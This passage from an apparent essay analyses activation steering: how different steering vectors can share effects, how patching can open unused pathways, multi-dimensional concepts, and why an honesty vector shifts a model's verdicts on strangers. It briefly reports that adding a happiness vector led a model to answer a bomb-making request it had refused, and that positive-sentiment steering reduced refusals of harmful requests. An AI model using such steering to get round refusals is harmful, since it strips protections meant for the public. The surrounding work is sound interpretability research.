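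Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how many directions the output ignores by counting the directions in which activations varied across 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 such directions out of Llama's 4,096. If they recorded one activation per prompt, the count could not have exceeded 200 in any model. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the output ignores the directions in which activations hardly vary. The proof is sound for small pushes, but the experiments do not show how different two steering vectors can be and still have the same effect in a real model.

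### Seven prompts, seven directions

Braun's seven types of training prompt provide better evidence that quite different vectors can have similar average effects. Each type uses one or more of three parts to make the two prompts in a pair differ: an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and the answer itself.

For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosines with each other of 0.07 to 0.86, or angles of about 86 to 31 degrees. Chance differences between samples can't explain most of these differences in direction, because with the standard prompts, a vector from 150 pairs usually had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs, and Braun used 250 pairs. The largest angles arose partly because some activations came from just before the answer and others from the answer itself, where the model predicts a different next token.

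All seven types nevertheless had a similar average effect, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs. The agreement was much weaker on individual questions, where the effects of vectors from prompts with only the five examples were even negatively correlated with those of many other types.

The vectors are therefore interchangeable on average but not on individual inputs. This counts against the simplest form of the uniqueness claim, that every reasonable set of prompts gives the same direction.

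All seven vectors could still share a single direction that produces their effects. If two vectors of length 1 share a component of length s and are otherwise orthogonal, their cosine is s². A cosine of 0.07 gives an s of about 0.26, so two nearly orthogonal vectors could get their whole effect from a shared component about a quarter of their length. To test this, an experimenter could steer with the average of the vectors, and then with what remains of each vector after the average direction is removed. If the remainders had no effect, the uniqueness claim would be plausible again. The conflicting results on individual questions suggest that the remainders do have some effect.

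### Interventions that open an unused route

Swapping or removing part of an activation seems to give better evidence than adding a vector, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that such experiments can also mislead. It examines activation patching, the method Tigges and colleagues used to exchange sentiment between reviews. An experimenter can insert a whole activation from another prompt or only the part along one direction. Inserting only that part may change the output as though the direction carried the concept, even when the model doesn't normally use it that way.

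In a toy example, an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for honest text and −1 for dishonest text, and the second is always 0 in ordinary use. Later layers ignore the first entry and output the second, so changing the second would change the output. The honest activation (1, 0) and the dishonest activation (−1, 0) both give an output of 0.

Now patch the dishonest activation along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The part of (1, 0) that lies along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5), and the part of (−1, 0) is (−0.5, −0.5). Replacing one with the other gives

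(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

and the output rises from 0 to 1. The diagonal direction seems to control honesty. In fact, the patch has used an entry that the model ignores to switch on an entry that never varies. Removing the diagonal direction misleads in the same way, because (−1, 0) becomes (−0.5, 0.5) and the output rises to 0.5.

Replacing the whole activation is a simple check. In this example, it turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0. If changing one direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation, the change has probably activated a pathway that is otherwise unused. The illusion can also occur with subspaces of several dimensions.

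This is also a reason to doubt that a direction is harmless just because activations never vary along it in ordinary use. The second entry never varies in ordinary use, but it is the only one that affects the output.

### Circles, corners and layers

Some concepts may need more than one direction to represent them. Billa cites a 2024 study by Engels and colleagues as evidence that some features occupy several dimensions. The study's best-known examples are the days of the week and the months of the year, whose representations are each arranged in a circle.

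Suppose a model's activations for the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1. Each step from one day to the next has length 0.87 and points about 51 degrees away from the previous step. The seven steps return to the starting point, so they add up to zero, and the mean difference for "one day later" is the zero vector. PCA on the steps doesn't find a leading direction either, because they vary equally in every direction in the plane. Yet the activations contain the order of the days perfectly, and rotating them by about 51 degrees would move every day to the next.

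A linear probe could still do well on this circle. One direction could separate January from July, so an experimenter who tested only those two months might conclude that the time of year lies along a line. Testing all 12 months would show that spring and autumn differ along another direction.

Other concepts lack a natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. give the example of whether a text is about an animal, which has no single counterpart in the way that male has female. They represent such a feature as a vector whose length matters as well as its direction, and a set of categories as a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Three categories could form a triangle, for example. They tested this account on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

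*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also finds these shapes where they shouldn't appear. Any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, so finding one is weak evidence about meaning. The idea may still apply to honesty, because someone can fail to be honest by lying, dodging the question or flattering. If these are different corners of such a shape, the vector from "untruthful" to "honest" is only one edge, and steering along it might not make an evasive answer more frank.

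Braun describes a third kind of exception, from a 2024 study by Csordás and colleagues. In small recurrent networks, the distance along an axis sometimes distinguished different items, like the layers of an onion, rather than measuring how much of something was present. Increasing the coefficient in such a network would produce a different item, not more of the same one. These were controlled experiments on small networks, so they show what is possible more than what is common in large language models.

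### The defence of local approximation

*From Weights to Activations* (2026), a paper on steering as a way of adapting models, relies on a "weaker claim" than the strong hypothesis: that approximate linear structure is stable and widespread enough for interventions to work reliably in practice. A short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, so a fixed vector may work well near the examples that produced it, whatever the concept's overall shape.

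The circle of months supports this defence only in part, because a straight-line approximation can work well for neighbouring cases and have the opposite of the intended effect on distant ones. The step from January to February differs in direction by only 30 degrees from the step from February to March, so adding it to February moves roughly towards March. Adding the same step to July moves back towards June.

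The architecture of language models also gives reason to expect a good deal of linear structure. Braun notes that many of a network's operations are linear apart from a constant shift, so a model can easily use features stored as directions. Layers also repeatedly rescale activations, which changes their length but preserves their direction.

The defence supports the use of steering as a tool better than it supports the larger conclusions people draw from steering. If a vector is only a local approximation, success on one set of prompts is weak evidence of success on others, and it no longer supports the universality claim. The word "reliable" is also hard to reconcile with the vectors that Tan and colleagues and Braun tested, which often shifted the model's behaviour in the wrong direction on individual inputs.

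### Why an honesty vector might change a verdict on someone else

In Vogel's prison question, a vector made from instructions about the model's own conduct changed its verdict on a stranger. This result raises the universality claim in practice, and it has at least four possible explanations.

The model may have a general concept of honesty that applies to any speaker. Because the vector also acts on the words of the stranger's question, later layers might process that question as though an honest person had asked it. This fits the favourable verdict when she added the vector and the harsher one when she subtracted it.

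Alternatively, the vector may only make words related to honesty more probable. The prison question is a poor test of this, because the prompt already contains the word "honest" and every answer repeats it. Lowering the probability of "honest" doesn't obviously produce "does not have honest intentions", though raising it could produce "has an honest intention". The vector might instead make "yes" more probable when added and "no" more probable when subtracted, whatever the question.

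The simplest role-play explanation doesn't fit the steered answers. The prompts told the model to pretend to be an honest or an untruthful person, so steering might have made it play one of those characters. The unsteered model doubted the stranger's honesty, so an honest character should have repeated that doubt and a liar should have denied it. Instead, the model trusted the stranger when steered toward honesty and doubted the stranger when steered toward untruthfulness. Role-play could still explain these answers if the model's honest characters trust people and its liars suspect them.

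Finally, the vector may carry positive sentiment, because "honest" is a compliment. Mood vectors can also change other behaviour. When Vogel added a happiness vector with a strength of 1.4, the model began to answer a request for bomb-making instructions that it had refused without steering. Zou and colleagues had already found that steering towards positive sentiment reduced refusals of harmful requests. A vector with a positive tone might well make the model's judgement of a stranger more favourable.

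These explanations predict different results in other cases.

| Test | General honesty | Related words | Role-play | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the vector and ask about a plainly dishonest person | "Dishonest" | "Dishonest" | "Honest", because the character lies | "Dishonest" |
| Add the vector and ask whether someone is kind | Little change | Little change | A frank answer | A kinder verdict |
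| Have the model answer with arbitrary labels such as "blue" and "green" | The effect remains | The effect mostly disappears | The effect remains | The effect remains |
| Add a happiness vector of the same length | Little change | Little change | Little change | The same effect |

A proper experiment would use a few hundred short descriptions of people, half of them clearly honest and half clearly dishonest. For each person, the model would answer both "Is this person honest?" and "Is this person dishonest?", so that a general preference for "yes" would cancel out. The experiment would measure the logits of the two verdicts rather than rely on one piece of text for each setting.

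Adding random vectors of the same length at the same layers would provide a baseline, with enough vectors to show a range of effects. Random directions may be too easy a comparison, because activations vary mostly along a few directions. A harder test would use differences between the activations for unrelated prompts, scaled to the same length.

An experimenter could test whether the effect is specific to honesty by using Vogel's template to make vectors for other favourable qualities, such as kindness, competence and happiness, and comparing their effects. The experimenter could also remove the happiness direction from the honesty vector, restore the vector's original length, and steer with it again. If the verdicts then stopped changing, positive sentiment would be the likely cause of the effect.

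One could test the role-play explanation by computing an honesty vector from templates that don't tell the model to pretend to be anyone, such as descriptions of honest and dishonest witnesses. If that vector changed verdicts as much as Vogel's did, the effect would not require the instruction to play a part.

The most informative control would test whether vectors transfer between speakers in both directions. A vector from the model's own honesty should change its judgments of strangers, and a vector from descriptions of strangers should change how honestly the model answers. A preference for favourable words could explain the first result, but it would not easily explain why the second vector made the model admit to its boss that it had been at a party.
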